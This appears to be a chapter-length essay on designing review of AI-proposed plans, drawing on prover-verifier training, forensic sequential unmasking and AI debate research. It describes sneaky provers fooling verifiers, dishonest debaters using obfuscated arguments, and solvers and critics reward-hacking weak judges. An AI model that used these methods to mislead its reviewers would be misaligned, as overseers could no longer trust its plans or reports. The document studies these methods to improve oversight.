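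Some claims are harder for a reviewer to check than others. If the proposer claims that a full copy of the data exists, it can name the location and the reviewer can look there. The claim that no program still reads the table is harder to check, because one overlooked program makes it false. The proposer can sometimes replace the second claim with one that is easier to check. For example, it could block access to the table for a month, long enough for the monthly jobs to run, and give the reviewer the log of failed requests. A reviewer who insists on checkable reasons may therefore get a safer plan as well as a better explanation.

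### Training a model to write for its checker

The justification also has to be one the checker can follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used grade-school maths problems with known answers to test whether training could produce such justifications.

Researchers first trained a model by rewarding it only for correct answers. It became accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. As the model's training went on, they became slower and less accurate, and their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve.

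Prover-verifier training proceeds in rounds. A small verifier model first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A much larger prover then earns rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. In the next round, a fresh verifier trains on a mixture that includes the prover's latest solutions, and a fresh prover trains against that verifier. Ideally, the final verifier accepts every correct solution from the helpful prover (completeness) and rejects every incorrect one that a similar model could write (soundness).

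Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find solutions that fooled the verifier. The helpful prover became more accurate, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more correctly. The contractors got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, although that result comes from a pilot study that may have been flawed. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's and more often correct. They were correct about 60% of the time, compared with about 80% for the model trained on accuracy alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax.

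Kirchner and colleagues tested variations on the method that matter for AI reviewers too. The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. A verifier of the prover's own size did not become more robust over the rounds, and they suspect this is because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. They also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, which resembles training an agent on approvals. With enough of this training, the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. In the deletion example, that kind of training would increase *q*.

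Every contractor judged a worked solution, so the experiment compares better and worse rationales but doesn't show how well people judge without a rationale.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the legibility tax arose partly because one text had to both solve the problem and justify the answer. They proposed letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into a readable proof. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, built this with small models. Their "translator" kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. On test problems it was 56.9% accurate, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a model given ordinary prover-verifier training. Kim and Lee also gave the translator a negative reward for making the solver's wrong answers more convincing than average. Its solutions became shorter and more structured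 over the rounds, but no people tested whether they were easier to check.

The translator's text doesn't show how the solver reached its answer, but this may not matter for checking the answer. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish explainability, an account of how a model reasoned, from legibility, which lets someone else verify the result however the model reached it. A reviewer of the deletion needs a legible rationale, because a restore test is good evidence whether or not it persuaded the proposer.

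Both teams needed training problems with known answers. To train on deletions, a developer would have to build practice servers, work out which tables can be safely deleted from each, and hope that habits learned there carry over to real servers.

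## The case for disclosure in stages: sequential unmasking in forensic science

Staged disclosure would give reviewers the explanations that blind review withholds, but only after they have recorded a first verdict. Forensic scientists have worked this idea out in detail because blinding alone cannot solve their problem. An examiner comparing a crime-scene fingerprint with a suspect's must eventually look at the suspect's print, and may then read the crime-scene print differently.

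### How expectations change what examiners see

Fingerprints from crime scenes are often smudged or incomplete, so the examiner has to decide which marks are real ridges and which are dirt or distortion. An examiner who has just studied the suspect's print knows which marks would complete a match.

The best-known failure followed the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, which killed 191 people (Kassin, Dror and Kukucka, 2013). Senior FBI examiners declared with "100%" certainty that a print from the investigation belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a Muslim lawyer in Oregon who was innocent. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) describes four ways bias could have entered the case. A computer search had ranked Mayfield's print as similar to the one from the scene. The examiners compared the two prints side by side without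 first analysing each alone. They knew that he was on an FBI watch list, and the colleagues who verified the match knew that the first examiner had already declared one. An inspector general's review concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief, had contributed to the error.

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, used that well-known error to test working examiners. Five fingerprint experts, with an average of 17 years' experience, had agreed to be tested at some point in the following year without knowing when. For each expert, the researchers found a pair of prints that expert had declared a definite match in a real case in 2000. Two other experts, who knew nothing of the study, confirmed all five matches. A colleague then gave each expert the old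 pair, said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched, and asked for a judgement based on the prints alone.

Only one expert called the pair a match again. Three called it a definite non-match, and one found too little information to decide. Telling the experts to ignore the background did not protect them from its influence, so telling a reviewer to disregard an AI's rationale may not work either.

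Dror and colleagues tested only five experts, and had no control group that re-examined old prints without the story. Experts also contradict themselves without such a story. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint experts who examined the same prints twice reached different conclusions 10% of the time. If that rate held here, four or more of the five experts would reverse themselves by chance less than once in 2,000 attempts, so chance is a poor explanation. Dror and colleagues add that even if they had tested ten times as many experts and none of the others had changed their minds, nearly a tenth of the total would still have done so. But they deliberately chose an extreme context, so we can't infer an error rate for ordinary casework from the result.

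A sample that mixes several people's DNA leaves room for interpretation, despite DNA evidence's reputation for objectivity. In *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, Dror and Hampikian (2011) used data from a gang-rape case in the US state of Georgia. Prosecutors needed corroboration to use the testimony of one assailant, who had named other men in return for a lesser sentence. The laboratory's analysts, who knew this context, concluded that one of the men "cannot be excluded" as a contributor to the mixture. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data, without the context, to 17 analysts at an accredited government laboratory. Twelve excluded the man, four called the data inconclusive and one agreed with the original conclusion.

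This is better evidence of disagreement than of bias. Seventeen colleagues who followed the same guidelines and knew nothing about the case still gave three different answers, so the original analysts might have reached the minority answer without any outside influence. The study did not randomly assign which analysts knew the story, and Dror and Hampikian concede that real casework makes firm conclusions hard to draw.

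### How strong is the evidence?

Critics had raised similar doubts about the staged procedure that *Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008) proposed for DNA laboratories. In a published reply, the biologist Jeffrey Wells agreed that a suspect's profile should not influence how an analyst reads a sample. But he wrote that nobody knew how often it did, so laboratories that adopted the procedure could not tell whether it had helped.

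Brent Ostrum, a document examiner at Canada's border agency, then went through the eight studies that Krane and colleagues had cited in their defence. Several had tested only students. One of these, with 48 forensic-science students, found no effect of context, and a study of 180 mental-health experts found no significant bias. A follow-up to the 2006 fingerprint experiment tested working experts, but the bias was mostly away from matches. The experts abandoned 5 of 24 earlier matches and only 1 of 24 earlier exclusions.

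Krane and colleagues answered that Ostrum had underrated one of the student experiments, a 1984 study of forged cheques. Its 12 participants were part-time students, but four were court-qualified document examiners working for the police and the other eight had finished their training. Six of them received biasing information and handwriting from one suspect. Four wrongly concluded that the suspect had signed the cheques, one was undecided and one cleared him. The other six received handwriting from three suspects and no biasing information, and all six correctly cleared everyone. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the experimenter changed two things at once, so either the lack of biasing information or the larger set of suspects could explain it.

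On the one-way bias, they pointed out that police mostly submit evidence they expect to be incriminating, which in practice pushes examiners towards a match. They also pointed out that a false exclusion can free a guilty person.

Later experiments support the claim that contextual bias exists. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) reports that Dror's main conclusion, that context can influence decisions, extends to recognising faces. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), participants compared an unknown perpetrator's face with three candidates, all innocent. They thought a candidate looked more like the perpetrator when a label marked that candidate as the software's closer match, although the experimenters had assigned the labels at random. Randomly assigned criminal histories had a similar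 effect. The software's label is similar to a proposer's claim to be "95% sure" of its plan. How often such influences cause errors in real laboratories is still uncertain.

### Sequential unmasking

A DNA test on a mixed sample produces a graph of peaks. Each peak may be an allele, one of the variants that people carry at a given place in the genome, or an artefact of the test. An analyst who knows the suspect's alleles has a reason to count a faint peak as real if the suspect carries that allele and to dismiss it as noise if not. Krane and colleagues proposed that the analyst decide which peaks are real before seeing the suspect's profile.

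1. The analyst interprets the crime-scene sample alone, recording the alleles, the number of contributors and the chance that the test missed some alleles. The analyst also writes down which alleles would include or exclude a person.
2. The analyst sees the profile of anyone whose DNA should be there, such as the victim, works out what remains, and updates the written criteria.
3. The laboratory calculates how common people who meet those criteria are in the population.
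4. Only then does the analyst see the suspects' profiles and compare them with the criteria.

Writing down the criteria in advance leaves less room to adjust them to fit a suspect. Krane and colleagues argue that laboratories could work this way when police have a suspect, because they already do so when they search a DNA database without one.

The procedure needs a second person, the case manager, who knows all the facts of the case and decides what to test and how. Useful details can then still guide the testing. For example, the material on which a stain was found may call for a particular method of extracting the DNA, and the case manager can choose that method without telling the analyst whom the police suspect. Krane and colleagues also recommend an information barrier between the two, since a case manager can leak details by accident.

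### Rules for changing a verdict

Sequential unmasking lets analysts revise their first reading as often as they like after seeing the suspect's sample, provided they document each change. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this was too permissive because documenting a biased change makes it visible but doesn't prevent it. A ban on revision would be too strict, since the suspect's sample can also help the examiner notice something they missed. Dror and colleagues proposed linear sequential unmasking (LSU), with three possible limits on revision.

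- A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or the share of the analysis that may change.
- It could let examiners add features to the first analysis but never remove any.
- It could require examiners to state their confidence in each part of the first analysis, and restrict changes to the parts they were sure of.

Dror and colleagues develop the last option furthest. An examiner might mark each feature green if it is certain, yellow if it is less certain and red if it is questionable. After seeing the suspect's sample, the examiner could revise a red feature with little justification, but revising a green one could trigger a blind review by another examiner, or the laboratory could prohibit it. If most features are red, the laboratory can ask several examiners to analyse the trace separately and agree on a reading before they see the suspect's sample. An FBI study gave Dror and colleagues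 some reason for concern about late revisions. In one false identification in the study, the examiner had substantially revised the first analysis after seeing the suspect's print.

LSU suits comparisons between a sample from the evidence and one from a suspect. In 2021 Dror and the psychologist Jeff Kukucka extended it to forensic work in general, including autopsies and crime-scene investigation, as LSU-Expanded (LSU-E). Examiners start with the evidence itself, then rank all other information by its biasing power, objectivity and relevance. Quigley-McBride and colleagues define biasing power as how strongly the information pushes towards a conclusion, objectivity as how little its meaning varies with the reader's beliefs, and relevance as how essential it is to the task. The least biasing, most objective and most relevant information comes next.

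*Operation makalu air crash* (2023) applies these properties to identifying crash victims from their teeth. The materials in the victim's old fillings and crowns are essential and come early, while a history of gum disease can wait. Asking a family "did the deceased have his upper right tooth extracted?" is strongly biasing because it suggests the answer.

Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned LSU-E into a worksheet for laboratories and used published experiments to rate common kinds of information on scales from 1 to 5, where higher numbers are worse.

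| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crime-scene sample | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| The suspect's sample, beside the crime-scene sample | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| A database's ranking of similar fingerprints | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Another examiner's verdict on the same material | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| The fact that the suspect confessed | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The examiner needs the suspect's sample, but seeing it can bias their judgment, so they should see it late. They should not see a confession or a colleague's verdict at all, because these can also bias them and have no bearing on whether two prints match.

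The three properties can lead to different orders, and LSU-E has no formula for weighing them against each other. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, offers a rough rule that examiners should see information that is very relevant and only slightly biasing, but that it may be right to withhold information that is only mildly relevant and extremely biasing. Cases between those extremes require judgement.

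### Blind verification

Laboratories often ask a second examiner to verify a result. In blind verification, the second examiner does not know the first examiner's conclusion. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite experiments in which verifiers who knew a colleague's conclusion tended to agree with it, so their agreement was not independent support for the conclusion.

An Oregon court accepted this argument in April 2024. According to Dror, it barred prosecutors from telling the jury that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusions, because the second had known those conclusions beforehand.

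Dror also describes how sharing information leads to counting it twice. If a DNA analyst knows that an eyewitness identified the suspect, the jury hears the eyewitness and then hears a DNA result that the identification may have influenced. Something similar could happen with the disk-space plan. The proposer writes that it has verified the backup, a first reviewer approves because of that sentence, and a second reviewer sees both the sentence and the approval. The second reviewer seems to have two reasons to approve, but both come from one unchecked claim.

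### Adoption, cost and benefit

In their reply to Ostrum, Krane and colleagues wrote that some crime laboratories had already adopted sequential unmasking. Dror reports that the FBI moved towards a linear approach at least partly in response to the Mayfield review. *Science serving justice*, on forensic practice in Africa, describes a tool that Camilleri and colleagues put into use to remove irrelevant case details. But Dror also cites a finding that more than 40% of requests for fingerprint comparison still include the suspect's criminal history.

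The benefit of sequential unmasking is harder to establish than its adoption. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), from a US research centre for forensic statistics, recommends the LSU-E worksheet to laboratories. When the worksheet's developers released it, they were still looking for laboratories to do initial testing and report how well it worked in their workflow. Wells's objection also has a practical basis. A laboratory seldom learns for certain who left a trace, so it cannot simply count its errors before and after a reform. It would have to slip samples of known origin into the normal workload.

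Krane and colleagues describe the cost of sequential unmasking as virtually nil and conclude, "When in doubt, sequentially unmask." Their estimate is plausible when one analyst only changes the order of the work, but a separate case manager and a blind second examiner take staff time. Ostrum also worries that a remedy adopted too early might cause worse problems than the bias, and cases where examiners withheld the wrong thing from themselves show how that could happen.

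### Context that examiners need

George Floyd died in 2020 after a police officer knelt on his neck for about nine minutes. The pathologist who carried out the autopsy declined to watch the widely circulated video first, saying this would avoid bias. The autopsy found fentanyl and heart disease but no overt injury to the airway, and someone who knew only that could easily settle on the wrong cause of death. Freeman and Strömmer (2021), in *Letter to the Editor re: Dror and Kukucka*, call the potential consequences of a choice like the pathologist's disastrous. They argue that the circumstances of a sudden death in custody are the starting point of the investigation and that examiners should never avoid learning them.

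Dror and Kukucka had themselves used the Floyd case as an example of how staging can impede an investigation, so the two sides agree more than their exchange suggests. They still need a way to decide which information is relevant to the task.

A dispute among medical examiners shows how hard it can be to tell relevant information from biasing information. In 2021 Dror and colleagues published a study in which 133 medical examiners judged whether a child's death was an accident or a homicide, and The New Republic reports that it helped to start a lasting feud in the profession. Dror worries that examiners may reach different verdicts on identical medical findings depending on who was caring for the child, because their experience links deaths in the care of a mother's boyfriend with homicide. A medical examiner could object that the carer's identity is evidence, since some situations really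 are more dangerous than others. But an examiner's experience consists largely of earlier verdicts, and if the same association influenced those verdicts, they will appear to confirm it whether or not it is true.

Freeman and Strömmer suggest a test for such cases that keeps the facts and swaps the people. In their version of the Floyd case, a large, muscular black man kneels on the neck of a slight white woman in handcuffs, and a legal prescription explains the fentanyl in her blood. Anyone who would call her death a homicide but hesitate to say the same of Floyd's has let something other than the facts affect the verdict.

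The information an examiner should start with also depends on the examiner's job. A fingerprint examiner decides whether two prints have the same source, and the suspect's history cannot help with that. A pathologist has to explain a death, which requires knowing the circumstances. A reviewer of AI plans is closer to the pathologist, because whether a deletion is acceptable depends on what the requester wanted and what else relies on the data. A staged review of plans should therefore start with both the request and the plan.

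### A staged protocol for plan review

In a proposed adaptation of the forensic procedures to AI plans, the case manager is a separate program or model that receives everything the proposer submits. It removes comments and persuasive names from the plan, sorts the statements in the rationale, and releases them in order.

| Stage | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer records |
|---|---|---|
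| 1 | The requester's own words and the bare plan | A verdict, a confidence level, and the facts that would make the plan safe or unsafe |
| 2 | Tool results, and those parts of the rationale that the reviewer can check | The result of each check, and a second verdict |
| 3 | Assurances and stated confidence | A final verdict, with the reason for any change |

At stage 1, the reviewer would probably reject, with high confidence, the version of the disk-space plan that pauses the nightly backup during the deletion. The reviewer also lists what it needs to know, including whether a backup restores successfully and why the plan pauses the backup. This list serves the same purpose as the DNA analyst's written criteria, because it sets what would count as a good reason before the reviewer sees any.

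In stage 2, the reviewer receives the migration output, the backup log and the job schedule. It also receives claims it can check, such as the number of rows in the new system, with a pointer to where it can count them. The schedule confirms that the backup job locks the table, which explains the pause. This stage also includes the proposer's admission that it could not find out whether the finance spreadsheet reads the table, because that shows the reviewer where to look without pushing it towards approval. The reviewer counts the rows, restores a sample and asks the finance team before recording its second verdict.

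At stage 3 the reviewer reads statements such as "I have verified the backup" and "95% sure this is safe". These can still expose a problem. If the log shows that nobody ran a restore, the first statement suggests that the proposer mistook something else for verification. The reviewer does not see earlier reviewers' approvals at any stage, for the same reason that forensic verification should be blind.

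The rules for changing a verdict have to differ from those of LSU. Banning changes to confident verdicts would be a mistake here, because a reviewer that sees only the commands will often be confidently wrong, as with the paused backup. At stage 2, the reviewer should therefore be free to change its verdict if it names the check that persuaded it. At stage 3, it may change an approval to a rejection. A change from rejection to approval would rest on assurances alone, so the case should instead go to a fresh reviewer that sees the material from the first two stages but neither of the earlier verdicts.

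Each entry in the log gives the old verdict, the new one, the item that prompted the change and whether the reviewer checked it. The log would also let the designer estimate *c*, the probability of conforming in the blind-review model given earlier. If a reviewer rejects 30 plans at stage 2 and switches to approval on nine of them after reading only assurances, *c* is about 0.3. If *c* is that high and the log shows no cases where stage 3 exposed a problem, the designer could reasonably drop stage 3.

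Some of this is easier with AI reviewers than in a laboratory. The 2006 fingerprint researchers had to use prints from about five years earlier and disguise the test, because examiners remember recent cases. A fresh copy of a model has no memory of earlier reviews, so a designer can routinely run Freeman and Strömmer's swap test. One copy reviews the plan labelled "95% sure", and another reviews the same plan and evidence labelled "60% sure". If their verdicts often differ, the stated confidence is influencing the reviewer.

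A language-model judge may anchor on its own first verdict. To reduce this risk, the designer could give a fresh copy the questions from stage 1 but not the verdict. The case manager is harder to protect because it has to read the persuasive text to sort it. It may let an assurance through as a checkable claim or discard an explanation that the reviewer needed. The extra stages also take time and computing, which is easier to justify for a permanent deletion than for an edit that anyone can undo.

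The forensic experiments tested people, so they are weak evidence about how language models respond to the order of information. A direct test would give the same set of plans, with planted errors, to four groups of reviewers. The first group would see only the request, the plan and the tool results, the second would see everything at once, the third would follow the three stages, and the fourth would stop after stage 2. Comparing the miss and false-alarm rates of the third and fourth groups would measure the effect of the assurances, and comparing those of the second and third would measure the effect of staging.

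## The case for showing the rationale with an opposing argument

Staged disclosure delays the proposer's assurances, but the reviewer still never reads a case against the plan. Supporters of the fourth position think a rationale is dangerous because it comes from one side, so they would show reviewers an opposing argument alongside it.

Some evidence suggests that people struggle to judge an argument when they hear only one side. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models tried to persuade people of true and false claims. False claims were as persuasive as true ones to people with little confidence in their own answer. They were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth, but few people were. Participants gave only 21% of their first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were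 wrong.

### Debate and consultancy

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks one. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. If that is true, each debater does best by being honest, because its opponent will expose any lie.

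Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example close to plan review. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a function in it returns the wrong value. The first system defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second objects to one step, which depends on a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the live servers run a different version from the documented one. The judge now only has to look up a version number, without having to understand the rest of the change.

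In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, and the judge can usually question the adviser. Experimenters introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate, and they usually make the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time.

Consultancy corresponds to informed review because the judge reads a proposal and its author's argument for it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likewise treats a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer as the judge in a consultancy. Many experiments also have judges answer without reading any argument, which corresponds to blind review.

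These experiments match plan review only loosely. Judges who get no argument often lack the source material too, which is like a blind reviewer of the deletion being unable to open the backup log. A real proposer also usually believes in its plan, while a consultant with an assigned answer argues for the wrong one half the time. That even split makes accuracy easy to convert to J, which is then twice the accuracy minus 1.

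### Judges who cannot see the evidence

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. Both debaters read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters and defended different answers to a hard question about it. The judge never saw the story, only the arguments and short quotes that the software marked as verbatim. In 91% of the debates, judges began close to even odds, so they had little to go on except what the debaters told them. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which a single person argued for one answer unopposed. The debates were also about a third shorter than the consultancies.

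The mistakes in consultancy and debate had different causes. In 52% of the consultancy errors, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, and a more skilled consultant would be better at this. In 46% of the debate errors, the honest debater had missed an argument or quote it could have used, and a more skilled debater would miss fewer. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer did better than consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not yet have been good enough at arguing or deceiving.

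In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results from language-model debaters on the same kind of question. The judges again could not see the story, and a tool verified the quotes.

| Judges | No argument | One advocate | Two opposing advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
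| People (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

For Khan and colleagues' human judges, J was 0.20 with no argument, 0.56 with one advocate and 0.76 with two. The first advocate raised J more than the second did, even though it argued for the wrong answer half the time. So a one-sided rationale can be much better than none if the reviewer has no other access to the evidence and can trust the quotes. The language-model judges gained little from one advocate but a lot from two.

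Khan and colleagues also made the advocates more persuasive, mainly by generating up to 16 drafts of an argument and having a model pick the one most likely to persuade a judge. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did, because the consultants improved most at defending wrong answers. Both debaters had read the same story, but the one defending the right answer had an advantage that grew with skill.

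*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) later found a weaker version of this pattern in debates on general-knowledge questions that tempt people into common errors. Accuracy rose with the judge's ability but stayed flat as the debaters grew stronger.

Khan and colleagues limit their result to cases where debaters can produce evidence the judge can verify. Without the quote tool, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) raises the same worry about debates over an image the judge cannot see, where an eloquent model could mislead the judge with an invented description.

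### Judges who can see the evidence

A reviewer who can access the server is in a different position from a judge who can't read the story. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks. They hid an article from the judge in three of them and hid nothing in the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science questions. The judges were language models, most of them weaker than the debaters.

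Debate beat consultancy on every task. It clearly beat the judge working alone only when the judge couldn't see the article, and a judge who read the article did at least as well without debate. On the other tasks, debate had little or no advantage over the judge working alone. Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat when the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

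They therefore also let the consultant choose its own answer, which is closer to what a real proposer does. Judges were then equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Adding an opponent made judges slightly worse at accepting right answers and much better at rejecting wrong ones.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) comes closest to plan review. A proposer wrote a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, and a weaker judge saw both the problem and the solution and decided whether the solution was correct. A critic could agree or disagree with the proposer. The table gives results for 976 programming problems, with two sizes of the model Qwen3.5. The score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones.

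| What the judge saw besides the problem | Smaller judge | Smaller judge, simpler instructions | Judge as large as the proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 |
| The solution and the proposer's defence of it | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| The solution and the critic's opening | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| The solution and a full debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 |

The first two rows, which correspond to blind and informed review, differ by 0.03 or less. The critic's opening adds between 0.05 and 0.19, and the proposer's defence then adds nothing. So the best arrangement in this experiment was in effect blind review with a critic. This counts against the half of the fourth position that favours showing the rationale, because the improvement came from the opposing argument. But the judge already had the problem statement, which determines whether a program is correct,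 whereas the deletion plan depends on facts, such as tonight's import, that may appear only in the rationale.

The critic helped in three of the five model pairings that Elasky and colleagues tried. In those three, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions than in consultancy and rejected about the same share of right ones. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judges seldom checked what it told them. One of these judges based 67–82% of its correct verdicts on its own checking in consultancy but only 16–31% with a critic, because it had started summarising the critic's testimony instead.

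Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. In their later account, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they add mathematics problems and conclude that debate helps only when the judge is above a certain level of ability.

### People with opinions of their own

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, a subject on which they already had views. Debate, in which two AIs argued opposing sides, raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Consultancy, in which one AI argued for one side, lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. When the consultant contradicted a judge's initial belief, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%.

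In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and collected 507 human judgements. The topics were ten little-known scientific and technical developments, and about half the judges began with a false general belief about their topic. The debaters knew more than the judges but had no hidden text to quote. Accuracy went from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

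This is weaker support for debate than it looks. The debate group started ten points lower, and the two groups finished nine points apart. With roughly 100 judges in each group, chance could easily produce that final gap. The improvement within the debate group is statistically significant, but those judges still did only a little better than random guessing.

Language-model judges gave mixed results on the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. Claude's drop could be chance, and its accuracy fell by a similar amount in consultancy. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Reading arguments can apparently make a judge less accurate even when it was mostly right beforehand.

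Carro and colleagues also combined several judges. People who read a debate and then voted, with more confident votes counting for more, went from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the question after the debate added nothing. In panels of three copies of one language model, discussion produced conformity. Judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority.

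An opposing argument does not remove every bias either. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) analysed the reasons judges gave for their verdicts on AI debates. Judges who relied on physical or concrete evidence were right more often, although the sample was small. No type of reasoning protected judges from the biases the experiment tested.

### Flaws that neither side can find

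In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported what they called the obfuscated arguments problem, which they had encountered in debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither side could find the mistake.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number too long for either debater to factor. Asked whether it has prime factors, the honest debater runs a quick test that proves it does. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that no prime factor is smaller than X and none is larger. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could use the same skill to factor the number. So the honest debater can only answer that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

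Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work, because a judge could learn to distrust it. They describe a more general method. The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It assumes the claim and repeats the process. After ten independent claims, the chance that all of them are true is about one in a thousand, so the debater's argument almost certainly rests on at least one falsehood, but the debater doesn't know which claim it is.

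The deletion plan could produce the same situation even if no one is dishonest. Suppose the proposer supports "no program still reads the table" with a separate claim about each of 400 programs. A critic with long experience of migrations suspects that one claim is false but can't name it. The reviewer checks 20 claims at random. If exactly one of the 400 is false, the reviewer has a 95% chance of finding nothing wrong. The reviewer would see the same long list, vague objection and clean sample if the plan were sound.

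*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes this as the primary failure mode for one step in its argument, and suggests that a newer kind of debate may avoid it.

That newer kind is Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate. The prover breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the estimator only has to give each one a probability. The burden is then on the prover to pick a claim and show that its probability is too high or too low. If the estimator gives each of the 400 claims a 99.5% chance and the claims are independent, the chance that all are true is only about 13%, and the prover loses unless it can show where those probabilities are wrong.

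The method also rejects some true arguments. At 99.9% per claim, the same argument has a 67% chance of being sound, so the verdict depends on differences in probability too small for anyone to estimate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee a win for an honest prover only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. Without stability, the method rejects more true arguments, but an honest estimator can still beat a false one on average. A 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the earlier definition of stability.

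In the deletion example, blocking access to the table for a month would give the proposer a stable argument, because the log of failed requests would test all 400 programs together.

### A critic for the deletion plan

Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that a critic of the deletion plan must be better than the reviewer at finding what is wrong with it. One way to achieve this is to give the critic more evidence. It needs the requester's message, the commands and the tool results, and it should also be able to read the query log and job schedule and restore a backup on a spare machine. It can then give the reviewer an objection that takes a minute to check, for example that a line in the billing job's settings still names the old table.

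The critic can be a copy of the proposer. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the same model filled both roles, and it judged 76–91% of solutions correctly although it solved only 60–74% of the problems itself. A different model of similar ability is still safer, because a copy tends to make the same mistakes.

The critic should start without seeing the rationale. If it first reads "I have verified the backup", it may not run a restore. In Elasky and colleagues' study, the critic committed to agreeing or disagreeing with the solution before anyone had argued for it. The study did not compare this critic with one that had read the argument first, so the benefit of blinding the critic is still a conjecture.

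The critic should eventually see the rationale, however. Otherwise it will keep objecting to the paused backup job, which the proposer can explain, and it can't point out that the log contradicts the proposer's assurance. After recording its objections, the critic could read the rationale, add new objections, and withdraw an old one only by naming the check that answered it. The plan would then go to the reviewer with the remaining objections and the parts of the rationale the reviewer can check.

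A critic should also be free to find nothing wrong. Requiring it to object every time makes sense in an experiment where half the answers are wrong, but if only 5 plans in 100 are bad, it will have to attack 95 good ones. A reviewer persuaded by a tenth of those attacks would reject nine or ten good plans.

Another danger is that a critic trained to block plans may learn to exploit the judge's biases. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's approval as the reward. Without a critic, the solver learned to get wrong answers approved, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. In early runs, however, the critic learned to write increasingly long objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured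 length. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this, but left the critic less room to explain a complicated objection.

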